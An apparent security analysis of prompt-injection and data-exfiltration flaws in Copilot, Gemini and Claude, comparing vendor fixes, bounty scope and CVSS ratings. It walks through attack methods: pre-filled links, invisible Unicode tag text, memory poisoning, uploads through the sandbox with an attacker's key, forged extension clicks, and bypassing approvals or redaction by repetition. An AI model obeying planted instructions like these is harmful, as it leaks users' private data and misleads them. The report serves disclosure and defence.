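Varonis had already used a pre-filled link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link whose prompt ran as if the victim had typed it and pressed Enter. The prompt told Copilot to put the victim's personal details in a web address on the attacker's server and open it.

Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but it applied only to the first request. The researchers got around it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. In their test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent the phrase on the second.

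The attacker's server could then keep replying with new instructions, which Copilot also followed. Each instruction could build on Copilot's previous answer, so inspecting the original link did not reveal what the attacker would eventually ask for. The theft continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details from past Copilot chats.

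Varonis argued that Reprompt in one respect required less of its victim than the zero-click EchoLeak, because Reprompt's victim did not have to ask Copilot anything. Someone who was signed in to Copilot but rarely used it would have been safer from an attack like EchoLeak than from one like Reprompt. Varonis has an interest in making its own discovery look serious, but the comparison is sound. Under both CVSS and Microsoft's AI table, requiring a click lowers an attack's severity, but how often the victim normally uses the product has no effect.

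Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. The fix took 135 days, slightly longer than the one for EchoLeak. Varonis's account includes no CVE number, score or severity grade.

Varonis wrote at the time that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers. Five months later it published SearchLeak, which began the same way on that product's search page. Taler was surprised that the method worked there, since Microsoft is supposed to protect the business version more strictly.

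### CoSnitch

By August 2026, when Varonis published its third attack, a link containing a prompt only filled in Copilot Personal's input box, and the victim still had to press Enter. Varonis found that adding an undocumented setting to the link once again made Copilot submit the prompt automatically.

The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot itself. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how they asked Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically and followed up on each explanation. In one refusal, Copilot named the setting and listed the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. The researchers built the link from that description, and it worked.

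One click on the link gave the attacker's prompt access to whatever the victim had connected to Copilot, which could include Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. It could then send the stolen text out by asking to summarise a web page whose address contained it. As with Reprompt, closing the tab did not stop the attack.

A prompt that ran this way could also write to Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Varonis showed separately that hidden text on a web page could do the same if the victim asked Copilot to summarise the page. An instruction planted either way influenced every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, and changing a password did not remove it. In one demonstration, the researchers made Copilot tell the user that a known vulnerability posed no risk.

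Microsoft has found numerous real-world attempts to plant such instructions through pre-filled links, to make assistants recommend particular companies. In its example, the link is behind a blog post's "Summarize with AI" button, which readers have good reason to click. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch itself.

| Attack | Product | What one click exposed | Time from report to fix | Microsoft's grade | Microsoft's CVSS score |
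|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Personal details and past chats | 135 days | Not published | Not published |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Work emails, meetings and files | Not published | Critical | 6.5 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Connected email, files and calendar, plus Copilot's memory | 230 to 260 days | Critical | 8.8 |

### How a one-click flaw can score 8.8

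Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301, has the same exploitability values as its advisory for SearchLeak, including required user interaction. The difference is in the harm, since Microsoft rated the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability all as high. CVSS combines the three as follows:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Adding the exploitability of 2.84 gives 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. Without the click, CoSnitch would have scored 9.8.

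Theft of whole emails justifies a high rating for confidentiality, and the ability to plant lasting instructions is a reasonable argument for a high integrity rating. The availability rating is harder to explain, because Varonis does not describe any way of putting Copilot out of service and Microsoft's own advisory lists the impact only as information disclosure. The score would have been 8.1 with no effect on availability, and 6.5, the same as SearchLeak's, with an effect on confidentiality alone. Microsoft's integrity and availability ratings therefore added 2.3 points, more than twice the effect of the click.

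Despite the high score, Microsoft took roughly eight months to fix CoSnitch, compared with four and a half for Reprompt. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and dates the fix to 18 August 2026. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis has explained the delay. Microsoft may have had to change how Copilot opens web pages and writes to its memory, both features that people use, which would probably take longer than disabling an undocumented setting. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft has not revealed what it changed.

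Other people besides Varonis's researchers probably found the flaw. Microsoft's advisory separately credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Anshuman Goel of Microsoft, and Spandan Pokhrel. An attacker could have found it too during the months it remained open.

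## Hidden characters in Gemini: a report Google closed as social engineering

In September 2025, the security firm FireTail told Google that a stranger could hide text in a calendar invitation by using characters that Gemini can read but people can't see. Google replied that it would take no action because the attack could only lead to social engineering, which means tricking a person. Yet in March 2025, Google had fixed a flaw in another Gemini product, even though the researchers' demonstration had produced nothing worse than a phishing link.

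### Text that only the model sees

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. Unicode's Tags block contains invisible copies of the ASCII characters, which are the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs* quotes a Unicode document saying that software without tag support does not display these characters and leaves the neighbouring text unchanged.

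An attacker can write a sentence in tag characters and place it after an ordinary one, a technique researchers call ASCII smuggling. The victim's screen shows only the ordinary sentence, but the stored text contains both. If the assistant's software passes every character to the model, the model can read the hidden sentence, because its training data included tag characters.

The white text in the landlord example worked differently. It consisted of ordinary characters, so she could have revealed it by selecting it with the mouse. Some press reports confused the two methods. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* described FireTail's attack as white text in a zero-size font, and Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) described it as very small text. A developer can delete tag characters before they reach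 the model, but that filter would not stop white text. Deleting tag characters loses little, since their main use today is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

### What FireTail showed

FireTail's researcher, Viktor Markopoulos, tested six assistants. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* describes a prompt that visibly asked for five random words but contained hidden text telling the model to print FireTail's name instead. Gemini printed the name. Grok and DeepSeek were also vulnerable, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) notes that by August 2024 Microsoft had already fixed an ASCII smuggling flaw that let attackers steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

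The test of the six assistants used direct injection, but Markopoulos also tried an indirect injection in Google Workspace, where Gemini can read a user's email and calendar. Writing as vict0ni, Markopoulos describes an invitation with the visible title "Meeting" and hidden text that made Gemini tell the invited user the meeting was optional. Other hidden text made Gemini give a false description, meeting link and organiser, while the calendar still showed the original details. The user did not have to accept the invitation for this to work.

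FireTail also gave the example of a shop that uses a model to summarise product reviews. A review could praise a phone in visible text and link to a scam site in hidden text, and the model would then recommend that site in its summary.

None of these attacks stole data, and Markopoulos's account describes only false details and links. But Cyber Security News wrote that the calendar attack gave the attacker "covert access to calendar data", and Android Authority warned in its headline that the flaw could send sensitive information to a stranger.

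Google had already blocked several common ways to use an injection for theft. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini blocked outside images, removed links that looked suspicious, and could ask the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting a calendar event. The false meeting link still got through, possibly because it led to FireTail's own harmless website.

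### Google's reply

FireTail reported the flaw on 18 September, received the "no action" reply, and had published its findings by 8 October. Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, but it did not plan to fix this flaw. According to Cyber Security News, the refusal led FireTail to publish.

BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasoning that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that fixing it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

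The argument that deleting tag characters wouldn't fix prompt injection is better than the headlines suggested. Deleting them would have removed one method of hiding text, but an attacker could still use white text or leave the instructions visible, since people who rely on Gemini for a summary may never read the original message.

FireTail argued that the attack exploits the user's trust in Gemini. A careful person may doubt a stranger's email but believe the same false details when their own assistant repeats them. A user who compared Gemini's answer with the calendar could notice that the organisers didn't match, but nothing visible in the invitation would explain why. FireTail sells a product that detects hidden characters, so it benefits from publicity about them. Still, the fix takes little work, and three of Google's competitors appeared to have made it.

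### The same characters in a coding tool

Google's argument about harm doesn't hold for every product that uses Gemini. In November 2025 Rehberger, who had earlier reported the image leak to Microsoft, tested Antigravity, a new Google tool for programmers. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red, describes a source-code file with instructions in tag characters. When the file entered the conversation, the Gemini 3 model followed the instructions and used the tool's command feature to download and run a program, without the attacker having to trick anyone.

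Visible instructions could also take over Antigravity, which by default let the model decide whether a command was safe to run. So the hidden characters were not the root of the problem, but a programmer who checked the file for malicious instructions would not have seen them. Google's reply to FireTail may therefore have been right about the calendar but wrong about Gemini models in general.

Rehberger had first reported the weakness when Gemini was still called Bard. He wrote that Google had not addressed it in the model or its API, so every application built on Gemini inherited it. He had made the same complaint about another Google coding tool in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. Google publicly listed known security issues in Antigravity and said its team was working on fixes.

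FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (January 2026) describes a related trick that hides a message inside an emoji using variation selectors, invisible characters that normally control how a symbol looks. It worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. The attack is weaker than the original because Gemini could not read the message until the visible prompt included decoding instructions.

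Google has not publicly reversed its decision on tag characters. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company reproduces publicly disclosed attacks, catalogues them, and generates variants to train and test its defences. He added that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." The article does not mention invisible characters. Google could have started filtering them without announcing it, but in the last public test, by Rehberger, Gemini still followed instructions hidden in them.

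Criminals have since begun to use invisible characters for a different purpose. Security Arsenal's *ASCII Smuggling Moves to Phishing* (2026) relays a Microsoft finding that attackers put them in real phishing emails to evade keyword filters.

### Impact and probability

When FireTail sent its report, Google handled most AI flaws of this kind under its programme for "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google considers that a security vulnerability requires a fix, but it often keeps a feature that carries an abuse risk and adds protections against large-scale misuse. A valid report therefore may not lead to the repair the researcher wanted.

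The programme set rewards by combining the attack's impact with its probability:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Impact covered harm such as privacy violations and financial loss, and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as the victim's ID or access to their device, and on how likely the victim was to notice. The panel could pay less if an attack required "unusual user interaction", but unlike Microsoft's bug bar, the rules did not set a lower grade for attacks that needed a click.

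On this grid, hidden characters make an attack worse because the victim is less likely to notice it. The calendar attack also needed little preparation, since anyone with the victim's address could send an invitation. A report rated low impact and high probability would have earned $1,337, but Google's panel weighed impact and probability only for reports that were in scope.

Google (2023) had published its first scope rules for AI reports two years earlier. The abuse programme's rules accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. FireTail's injection was invisible, but it changed only Gemini's answer. The rules also accepted injections into tools whose responses are "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". FireTail could have argued that a person who joins a meeting through a false link has made such a decision, but Google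 evidently did not read the rule that broadly.

In the programme's first year, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led the product team to make a change, which was similar to the rate across Google's other bounty programmes.

### The rules since October 2025

Google announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025, about two and a half weeks after FireTail's report. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented it in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* as a single set of rules for security flaws and abuse risks. Google's staff admitted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* that researchers had found the old scope unclear.

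The new programme has eight categories. The table combines the category descriptions in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* with the payments in Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*.

| Category | What the attack does | Maximum base payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
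| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's information without approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a warning | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's confidential parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets at data that access rules should protect | Lower |
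| Unauthorised usage | Turns on server features without permission | Lower |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the service working for others | Lower |

Google pays the most for reports about its flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini app, Gmail and Calendar. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise the top payment to $30,000.

Google's AI bug bounty excludes direct prompt injections, along with jailbreaks and alignment problems, but indirect injections qualify if they cause one of the harms in the table. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples, a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that Google had excluded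 prompt injections, while TechRadar listed them among the flaws that Google would pay for.

Google made the exclusions because it considers a bounty programme the wrong place for complaints about what a model writes. It wants users to send these through the feedback function in each product, which also records the model version and the context of the conversation. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that safety staff need this information to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. In 2024, Google had given another reason, that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and stopping them all may be impossible. The same is probably true of indirect injections, but Google pays for reports of those, and the harm they can do to another person explains the different treatment.

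The new rules would probably not have helped FireTail much. Despite its name, the "phishing enablement" category doesn't fit the calendar attack, because it requires web code planted on a Google site, and FireTail had only made Gemini repeat false text and a link. Even if Google had accepted the report in that category, the base payment would have been at most $5,000.

Google does not appear to have changed these rules in 2026. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* announced live hacking events for 2026 but no new AI rules. In May, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reported an overhaul of the Android and Chrome programs.

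### An accepted report that Google did not fix

Google had faced a similar question in 2024 and accepted the report. Capitella's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* describes an attack that the security firm WithSecure reported on 19 May of that year. An attacker emails the victim instructions for Gemini, and the victim later asks Gemini to summarise recent messages. Gemini finds a secret, such as a login code, in another email and encodes it to look like a random string. It then adds a notice to the summary that offers the victim a new version of Gemini and asks them to submit the string as an activation code. If the victim submits it, the attacker gets the secret.

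Capitella had also tried to extract the secret with less help from the victim. When Gemini tried to put it in an image's address, the chat ended with an error, and attempts to put it in a link also failed. Only the version that persuaded the victim to carry the data out still worked.

On 30 May Google classified the report as an abuse risk, and the next day it told WithSecure that it would not fix the problem for the time being. Capitella, whose firm had found the flaw, credited Google with blocking the most serious kinds of theft and said this sort of social engineering is hard to stop.

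### Three reports that Google did fix

The security firm Tenable reported three Gemini flaws to Google between December 2024 and April 2025. Google paid a bounty for each and fixed them all, as Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes.

One flaw was in Gemini's browsing tool, which fetches web pages. An injected prompt could make Gemini request a page from the attacker's server and include the user's saved information and location in the address. Because the data left in the request, the attack avoided Google's restrictions on images and links, and the user didn't have to click anything. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* records that Google called the flaw an abuse risk the day after the report and gave it a severity of "S2" seven weeks later. S2 was presumably a grade on Google's internal bug scale, since the bounty category with the same label did not exist yet. Google fixed the flaw 13 days after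 assigning the grade.

Another flaw involved search history, which Gemini used to personalise its answers. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) explains how a malicious website could add searches containing instructions for Gemini to a visitor's Google history. When the visitor next used Gemini, it could show a link with their personal information in the address. The information leaked only if they clicked the link. Google classified this as an abuse risk too, and paid for the report within six days. The repair took much longer, and Google twice asked Tenable to delay publication while it worked on a fix. It eventually withdrew the vulnerable model.

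The remaining flaw was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains the activity logs of services on Google Cloud. Those logs record some of the text visitors send, so an attacker could leave instructions in a company's log by sending a request to its public service. When an employee asked Gemini about the log, the answer included the attacker's phishing link. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) records that Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries.

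### Whether data theft explains the difference

| Report | What the researchers demonstrated | What the victim had to do after the injection | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WithSecure, 2024 | Gemini displayed a secret from the victim's email | Submit the secret as a code | Abuse risk, not fixed |
| Tenable, Cloud Assist | Gemini displayed a phishing link | Click and be deceived | Fixed in 76 days |
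| Tenable, search history | Gemini put personal data in a link | Click | Abuse risk, fixed within 112 days |
| Tenable, browsing tool | Gemini sent personal data to an outside server | Nothing | Abuse risk, fixed in 63 days |
| FireTail, 2025 | Gemini gave false meeting details and a false link | Believe them or click | No action |

Whether a flaw allowed data theft explains most of the outcomes in this table. Google fixed both flaws that put personal data into a web request, and it took no action on the one FireTail reported, which stole nothing. Google also didn't fix the flaw WithSecure reported, which could lead to theft only if the victim copied out the secret and submitted it.

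Cloud Assist is the exception, because Google confirmed the flaw, paid for it and fixed it even though Tenable had demonstrated only a phishing link, which is social engineering by any ordinary definition. Google may have considered what else an attacker could do with the flaw. Tenable argued that an attacker should also be able to make Gemini look up a company's cloud resources and put the results in a link, but it did not demonstrate this. An attacker could also have planted instructions in the logs of many public services at once, without an account on any of them.

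Whether an attack required a click does not explain the outcomes either. The search-history attack needed one and the browsing attack did not, but Google paid for and fixed both. It fixed the browsing flaw sooner, although it may have found restricting one tool easier than replacing a model. The "abuse risk" label was even less predictive, since Google gave it to WithSecure's report and to two of Tenable's.

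The type of repair may have mattered more. Google could remove links from log summaries or restrict what the browsing tool sent without making either product unusable. WithSecure's attack had no comparable step to block, because Gemini only displayed text and the victim had to act on it. This would also fit a later case reported by CyberScoop. In early 2026, Google took less than two months to patch an Antigravity flaw that let an injection run an attacker's code despite the tool's Secure Mode. Google could repair the gap in Secure Mode without making the model immune to injection.

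But FireTail's attack was also easy to fix. Google declined to fix it, arguing that users would be just as easy to deceive afterwards. Much the same objection could apply to the Cloud Assist fix, which left the phishing address visible as plain text for an employee to copy. Google has not explained why it treated the two cases differently. Different people may have made the decisions, since the Google Cloud product team fixed Cloud Assist and FireTail's report concerned Workspace.

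## Links and forged clicks in Claude: flaws fixed in stages

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had flaws much like Copilot's. In 2026 researchers published attacks that reached it through pre-filled links, its Chrome extension and web pages it read. Anthropic fixed most of the flaws, often one part at a time. It does not appear to have published severity ratings for them, and in several cases its response depended instead on whether it already knew of the flaw.

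### Claudy Day

On 18 March 2026, the security firm Oasis Security published an attack called Claudy Day. It began with a link that opened claude.ai with a prompt already filled in. Users can normally read such a prompt before pressing Enter, but Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, explains how an attacker could hide instructions in HTML tags, the code that formats web pages. The input box did not display the tags, but Claude received them. A user might see only a request to summarise the news and, by pressing Enter, also tell Claude to search her past chats.

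The hidden text appeared in the conversation after the user sent it, so an attentive user would notice something was wrong, but by then Claude might already have followed the instructions.

Getting the data out was harder. Claude refused to open suspicious web addresses, and its tool for fetching pages was not available at the start of a conversation. Claude can also run code in a sandbox, but the sandbox blocks connections to most outside servers. Luz noticed that the sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's service for developers, which can store files. The hidden prompt included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Once Luz had presented the upload as a programming exercise, Claude wrote a private conversation to a file and uploaded it to that account. The attack worked even if the victim had not connected an email account or any other service to Claude.

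The attacker still had to get someone to click the link. Anthropic's claude.com site had an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains. Google checks that the address displayed in an advert has the same host as the advert's link, and a link through the redirect passed that check. An attacker could have bought a search advert that displayed claude.com and led to the prepared chat. The attacker could also have used Google's advertising tools to show the advert only to people on a list of email addresses.

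Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Oasis published *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), which said the other two flaws were "currently being addressed". Oasis kept that wording when it updated the page on 27 May. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* reports that Anthropic had also fixed the redirect by mid-July, but describes the upload to an attacker's account as still possible in Claude.

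### The file service

Anthropic had known about the file service for months. Rehberger reported it on 25 October 2025 as part of an attack that did not need a link. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a user asks Claude to summarise a document, and instructions in the document make Claude save the user's last conversation and upload it with the attacker's key.

Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it was a model safety issue. Five days after the report, it told Rehberger that closing it had been a mistake and that data-leaking flaws like this one were in scope. Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

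In January 2026 the firm PromptArmor used the same route to steal files through Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, as Willison noted at the time, so Claudy Day was at least the third public demonstration of it.

Vendors usually respond to such attacks by closing the exfiltration channel, but with Claudy Day Anthropic closed the entry point first. That stopped Oasis's attack, but a document like Rehberger's could still have used the channel. Anthropic could not simply block the sandbox from contacting its servers because, as Luz accepts, code there has legitimate reasons to do so. Rehberger had suggested a narrower fix: let the sandbox use only the account of the person who is logged in. Anthropic may have made such a change on its own servers without announcing it, but Oasis had not reported one almost nine months after Rehberger's report.

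### PromptFiction

On 15 July 2026 Oasis published a related attack that did not need the victim to press Enter. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, opens when a user clicks a special type of link, as an email program opens when someone clicks an email address. The link could also carry a prompt, which the desktop application submitted immediately, whereas the website left such prompts waiting in the input box.

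The prompt appeared in the conversation afterwards, but Claude Desktop collapses long messages to their first few lines, so an attacker could begin with a harmless request and put the real instructions further down. With a standard installation, one click was enough to send the victim's past conversations to the attacker through the file service.

The attack could do more on computers where the user had installed Anthropic's Filesystem Server, an add-on that lets Claude read and change local files. Claude might ask the user to approve each change, so Oasis used the planted prompt to instruct Claude to wait and make any program it wrote later in the conversation connect to the attacker's computer. When the user asked for a program, she expected Claude to write a file and had good reason to approve it. Running the program then let the attacker run code on her machine.

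Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321 of Claude Desktop. Luz explains in *PromptFiction* (2026) that a prompt from such a link now waits for the user to read and send it. The website already worked this way, but Claudy Day had shown that pressing Enter protects users only if they can see everything they are sending.

Oasis gives no severity rating from Anthropic and no date for either its report or the fix. In *Claude Desktop failing to open for some users* (2026), a notice about an unrelated fault, Anthropic told users on 25 February to install version 1.1.4328. The PromptFiction fix came in version 1.1.2321, which has a lower number, so Anthropic had probably released it by then. If so, Anthropic fixed PromptFiction, the more dangerous of the two flaws, at least three weeks before Oasis published Claudy Day and more than four months before it published PromptFiction.

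In SecurityBuzz's *PromptFiction Turns Claude Feature Into Attack Vector*, Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, credited Anthropic with moving quickly but said nobody had published the time from report to patch. Outsiders can't check the speed without the date of the report.

Another researcher had independently reported PromptFiction before Oasis did. Oasis published with Anthropic's permission after learning that this researcher did not plan to publish.

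### Three attacks through the Chrome extension

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that can read pages and act on websites where the user is logged in. Researchers have repeatedly attacked its onboarding feature, which runs sample tasks for new users. In the original design, a page on claude.ai could send the extension a prompt, which Claude would treat as the user's own.

An attack called ShadowPrompt let any website use this feature. Koi, which sells a product that monitors browser extensions, explains in *ShadowPrompt* that the extension accepted prompts from every address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted software from Arkose Labs, which makes the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. An old version of a puzzle was still online, with a flaw that let an attacker run code on the page. A malicious website could load the puzzle invisibly and use it to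 send Claude a prompt. The victim only had to visit the website. In a demonstration, Koi used the attack to steal a key to the victim's Google account.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January, 20 days after the report, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted prompts only from claude.ai itself. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension were still at risk from the puzzle. Koi then reported the puzzle to Arkose Labs, which fixed it on 19 February. The whole case took 60 days.

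The new check confirmed that a message came from a page on claude.ai, but not who had written it. Other browser extensions can run code on pages the user visits, and in late April the firm LayerX showed that an extension could use this ability to send Claude prompts from claude.ai, an attack it called ClaudeBleed. LayerX also found that the extension could get past Claude's requests for approval by sending "Yes, proceed" repeatedly until it worked. In May Anthropic stopped accepting free text from the page and allowed only requests for nine fixed tasks.

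Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those nine tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude for Chrome waited for the user to click a particular button on claude.ai, then started the task attached to it. Another extension could create the button, choose a task and produce the click in software. Browsers mark such clicks as untrusted, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark. The attacker could no longer write the prompt, but three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar and most recent Google document. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that Anthropic's list restricted which requests Claude for Chrome would accept, but not who could make them.

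| Attack | Who could start it | What Claude could be told to do | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Any website the user visited | Anything | Accept messages only from claude.ai itself |
| ClaudeBleed | Another extension | Anything | Accept only nine fixed tasks |
| Forged click | Another extension that could run code on claude.ai | One of the nine tasks | None by 14 July 2026 |

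### Two ratings for one forged click

Manifold scored the forged click 7.7 (high) in the extension's default mode, where the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything. It raised the score to 9.6 (critical) for users who had switched on "Act without asking", which lets the task run without approval. Both scores were Manifold's own, and The Hacker News found no CVE or advisory from Anthropic as of 14 July.

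If Manifold used version 3.1 of CVSS, the missing approval cannot account for the whole difference of 1.9 points, because user interaction changes a score by little more than one point in that version. Manifold must then have changed another value too, probably the one for harm, since some of the nine tasks do more than read data. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* mentions one that clicks unsubscribe links in the user's email and another that changes sales records. One combination of values gives exactly 7.7 and 9.6. It records no user interaction in either mode and raises only the effect on integrity, from none to high. If Manifold used those values, it did not count the approval as user interaction.

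Manifold also reported that the extension's side panel read its approval setting from the panel's own web address, so an address with the right value opened the panel with approval already off. A warning appeared only after the panel had started in this mode. An outside attacker could not open such an address, and Manifold presented this as a weakness that would make a future flaw worse.

### Anthropic's answer

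Manifold sent both reports on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both. It closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." It closed the other as informative, saying that only the extension sets the value, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

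The second decision is easy to defend, because Manifold had not shown an attack. The first was a reasonable way to file the report, since both attacks depended on the extension trusting whatever happened on claude.ai. But Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, and Manifold found that the relevant code in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, was identical to the code it had first tested eight releases earlier. The Hacker News unpacked the new version and also found both weaknesses. Outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

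By 7 July, the forged-click flaw had gone unfixed for 47 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic took to repair the extension after ShadowPrompt. This makes sense if Anthropic ranked the flaws by severity, because ShadowPrompt worked from any website and could make Claude do anything, while the forged click needed a rogue extension and could start only nine tasks. The delay does not seem to be due to the difficulty of the repair, since Manifold's researcher, Ax Sharma, believed that one extra line of code would make the extension reject forged clicks. Anthropic may have preferred to wait for a broader repair. Until then, users could protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions they didn't trust.

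### What a click proves

A click shows consent only if a person made it and knew what it would do. No person made the forged click. Checking the browser's mark would catch that, but it would not stop several of the other attacks, which used genuine clicks from people who could not have known what they were agreeing to.

| Attack | What the user did | What the user could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
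| Claudy Day | Clicked a link and pressed Enter | The harmless part of the prompt |
| PromptFiction | Clicked a link | Nothing about the prompt |
| PromptFiction with file access | Clicked a link, then approved a file she had asked for | That Claude was writing a file, but not that the attacker had influenced it |
| ShadowPrompt | Visited a website | Nothing |
| Forged click, default mode | Approved a task | That Claude was about to start a task she had not requested |
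| Forged click, approval off | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the approval in the forged-click attack gave the user a fair chance to refuse. Severity systems do not distinguish user actions that offer such a chance from those that do not. Under both CVSS 3.1 and Microsoft's AI table, Claudy Day and PromptFiction would count as attacks that need user interaction, and would be rated lower for it. Claudy Day required more of the victim than PromptFiction did, but having to press Enter on a prompt with invisible instructions offered little protection.

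The attacker's software forged the click that the extension was designed to wait for, so with approval off, the victim did nothing. Someone rating the flaw from a short description could see that the extension waits for a click and wrongly conclude that the attack needs user interaction. A rating should be based on what the attacker needs the victim to do.

### A leak that earned no bounty

Anthropic also said it already knew about a flaw that it did fix. On 9 July 2026, Ayush Paul published an attack on the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic did not let Claude open addresses that Claude had composed, because a planted prompt could steal private data by telling Claude to put it in an address. Willison (2026), who had admired this rule, explains the gap that Paul found. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also follow links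 on pages it had already fetched.

Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, with a page for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site told Claude it had to find its user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. Claude did so, and the order of its requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Only Claude saw these instructions, because the site showed other visitors something different. The user did not have to click anything on the site.

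According to dyb in *The Read-Only Lie*, Anthropic confirmed the flaw through HackerOne and stopped Claude from following links on outside pages. This deterministic fix made the tool less useful, because following links is a normal part of reading the web. Anthropic paid Paul nothing, saying its own staff had already identified the problem.

Outsiders can't verify that, but it is plausible. In September 2025, Willison had quoted Anthropic's documentation for the developer version of the tool. The documentation said that Claude could open addresses found in earlier results, and it warned of a "residual risk" that data could leak. Anthropic therefore knew the general danger, though the warning does not show that it had thought of an attack like Paul's. Even if Anthropic had already found the leak, it had not fixed it when Paul reported it.

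Bug bounties normally don't pay for flaws the company already knows about, and Microsoft has a similar rule. This rule keeps a company from paying many people for the same discovery. But researchers can't know what is on a company's internal list, and the longer a company leaves a known flaw open, the more reports of it the company will turn away.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's public rules do not specify whether prompt injection is in scope. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in its systems, such as cross-site scripting, but excludes social engineering, adversarial testing of models, and "content issues with model prompts and responses". On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme on HackerOne to new reports and directed researchers to its bug bounty on the same platform (Anthropic, 2026).

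The bounty rules of the same date exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and ask researchers to email Anthropic about them instead. They also exclude social engineering. An injection that steals data could be in or out of scope under these rules, because it starts with a model following text it should ignore and ends with a breach of someone's account. Anthropic told Rehberger in October 2025 that data theft is in scope, but the rules published six months later omit this.

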